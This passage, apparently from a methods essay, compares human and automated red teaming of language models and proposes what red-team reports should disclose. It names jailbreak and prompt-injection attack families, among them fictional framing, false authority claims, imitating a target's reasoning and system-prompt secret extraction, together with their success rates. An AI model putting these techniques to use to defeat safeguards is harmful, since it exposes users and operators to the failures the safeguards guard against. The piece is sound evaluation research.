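In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared their automated questions with 2,598 opening questions from an earlier project's dataset, written by people paid to provoke chatbots. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained attacker's and at most 19% of those from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that people and models concentrate on different failures. The difference in tone makes that plausible, but an offensive question and a polite one can expose the same failure. The people also wrote their questions before this study, so they couldn't adapt to its chatbot.

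Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people could see the target's reasoning and tool calls after each submission and adapt their attacks. As a group, the competitors succeeded in every scenario where the automated search had failed. It is less clear whether the search had missed whole families of attacks or only the right wording.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) seems to show the opposite. The 3% to 5% of users in its data who automated their attacks had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual attackers. But users chose their own methods, and those who can write attack programs may be better attackers to begin with. The results are also compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, because an average manual attacker can do worse than an automated one while a large crowd, which is scored by its best member's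 result in each scenario, does better than both.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, a more recent automated attacker, on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge described by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario, had a model write a new one, and ran it against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human red teamers had. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider.

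That caveat matters because the test fixed the scenario, the goal and the place for the attack in advance, so GPT-Red only had to write the text that went there. A person who noticed an unexpected way into the system would have gained nothing from it in this test. A count of successful scenarios also can't show whether GPT-Red found the same families of attacks as the human attackers or different ones.

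One result tests the overlap indirectly. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed the human attacks from the challenge. None succeeded, apart from one that the grader had misjudged. This suggests that defences learned partly from GPT-Red's attacks also cover the human ones. However, GPT-5.6 may have become more robust for other reasons, and nobody had adapted the human attacks to it. Another research group independently discovered GPT-Red's trick of imitating the target's reasoning, so other searchers can find at least one of its strongest families of attacks.

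Comparisons between attackers also depend on how hard the tasks are. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, so a test with only easy tasks would have made the two attackers look equally good.

Comparisons on software bugs can be one-sided as well. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, compares language-model agents with a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference flaws of several kinds, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but none of the insecure connections and only 8% of the missing resource limits. Snyk's analyser scored 100% on everything because it had defined the reference set, so the comparison cannot reveal any flaws the analyser missed.

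The earlier check by Deng and colleagues was also one-sided, but in the opposite direction. They counted how many of FuzzGPT's new bugs an older fuzzer could reach, but not how many of the older fuzzer's bugs FuzzGPT would miss. A fair comparison would give a fuzzer and a language model equal time on the same programs, pool all the confirmed bugs, and list those that only one of them found. The same design works for attacks, with attack families in place of bugs.

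### What a red-team report should state

A list of successful families is hard to interpret without the number of times the search tried each one. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an automated agent tried to make models reveal secrets from their system prompts, and 170 of its 300 successes involved a language other than English, mostly French. These counts don't show that French is an especially effective language for attacks, because the agent tried French first and the study counted only the first success on each model. Other languages could be credited only with models that French had failed to break. The paper explains this and doesn't rank the languages.

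Failures need the same information. Suppose a search produces these results:

| Family | Valid attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 1,700 | 340 |
| False claims of authority | 291 | 0 |
| Requests in code | 9 | 0 |
| Gradual conversation | 0 | 0 |

The three zeros mean different things. If the attempts were independent, the success rate is probably below about 1% for false claims of authority but could be as high as 28% for requests in code. The search included no gradual conversations, so the report should list them as untested. Reporting only the overall success rate of 17% would hide these differences.

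Some researchers already report more than success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures: discoveries per unit of time, coverage of six threat categories, severity, false positives, reproducibility, and distance from known attacks. These make it easier to judge the attacks a search found. To judge what it may have missed, a reader also needs to know how the search worked. A report should therefore state:

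- the attacker model, including its version, instructions and sampling settings;
- its refusal rate in each harm category, along with the share of outputs that were valid attacks;
- the seeds and examples, where they came from, which families they belong to, and which families the builder held out;
- the operators, including what they could not change, such as the harmful question or the number of messages;
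- the schedule, including any guaranteed share for each operator and the rule for abandoning a seed;
- the budget in both calls and tokens, because they can give different impressions (in OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer made more than eight times as many calls as Crescendo but used only about 1.5 times as many tokens);
- the families found, with the labelling rules, the number of successes in each, and the judge's error rate on a sample that people checked;
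- the number of valid attempts in every family, including families that never succeeded and those the search never tried.
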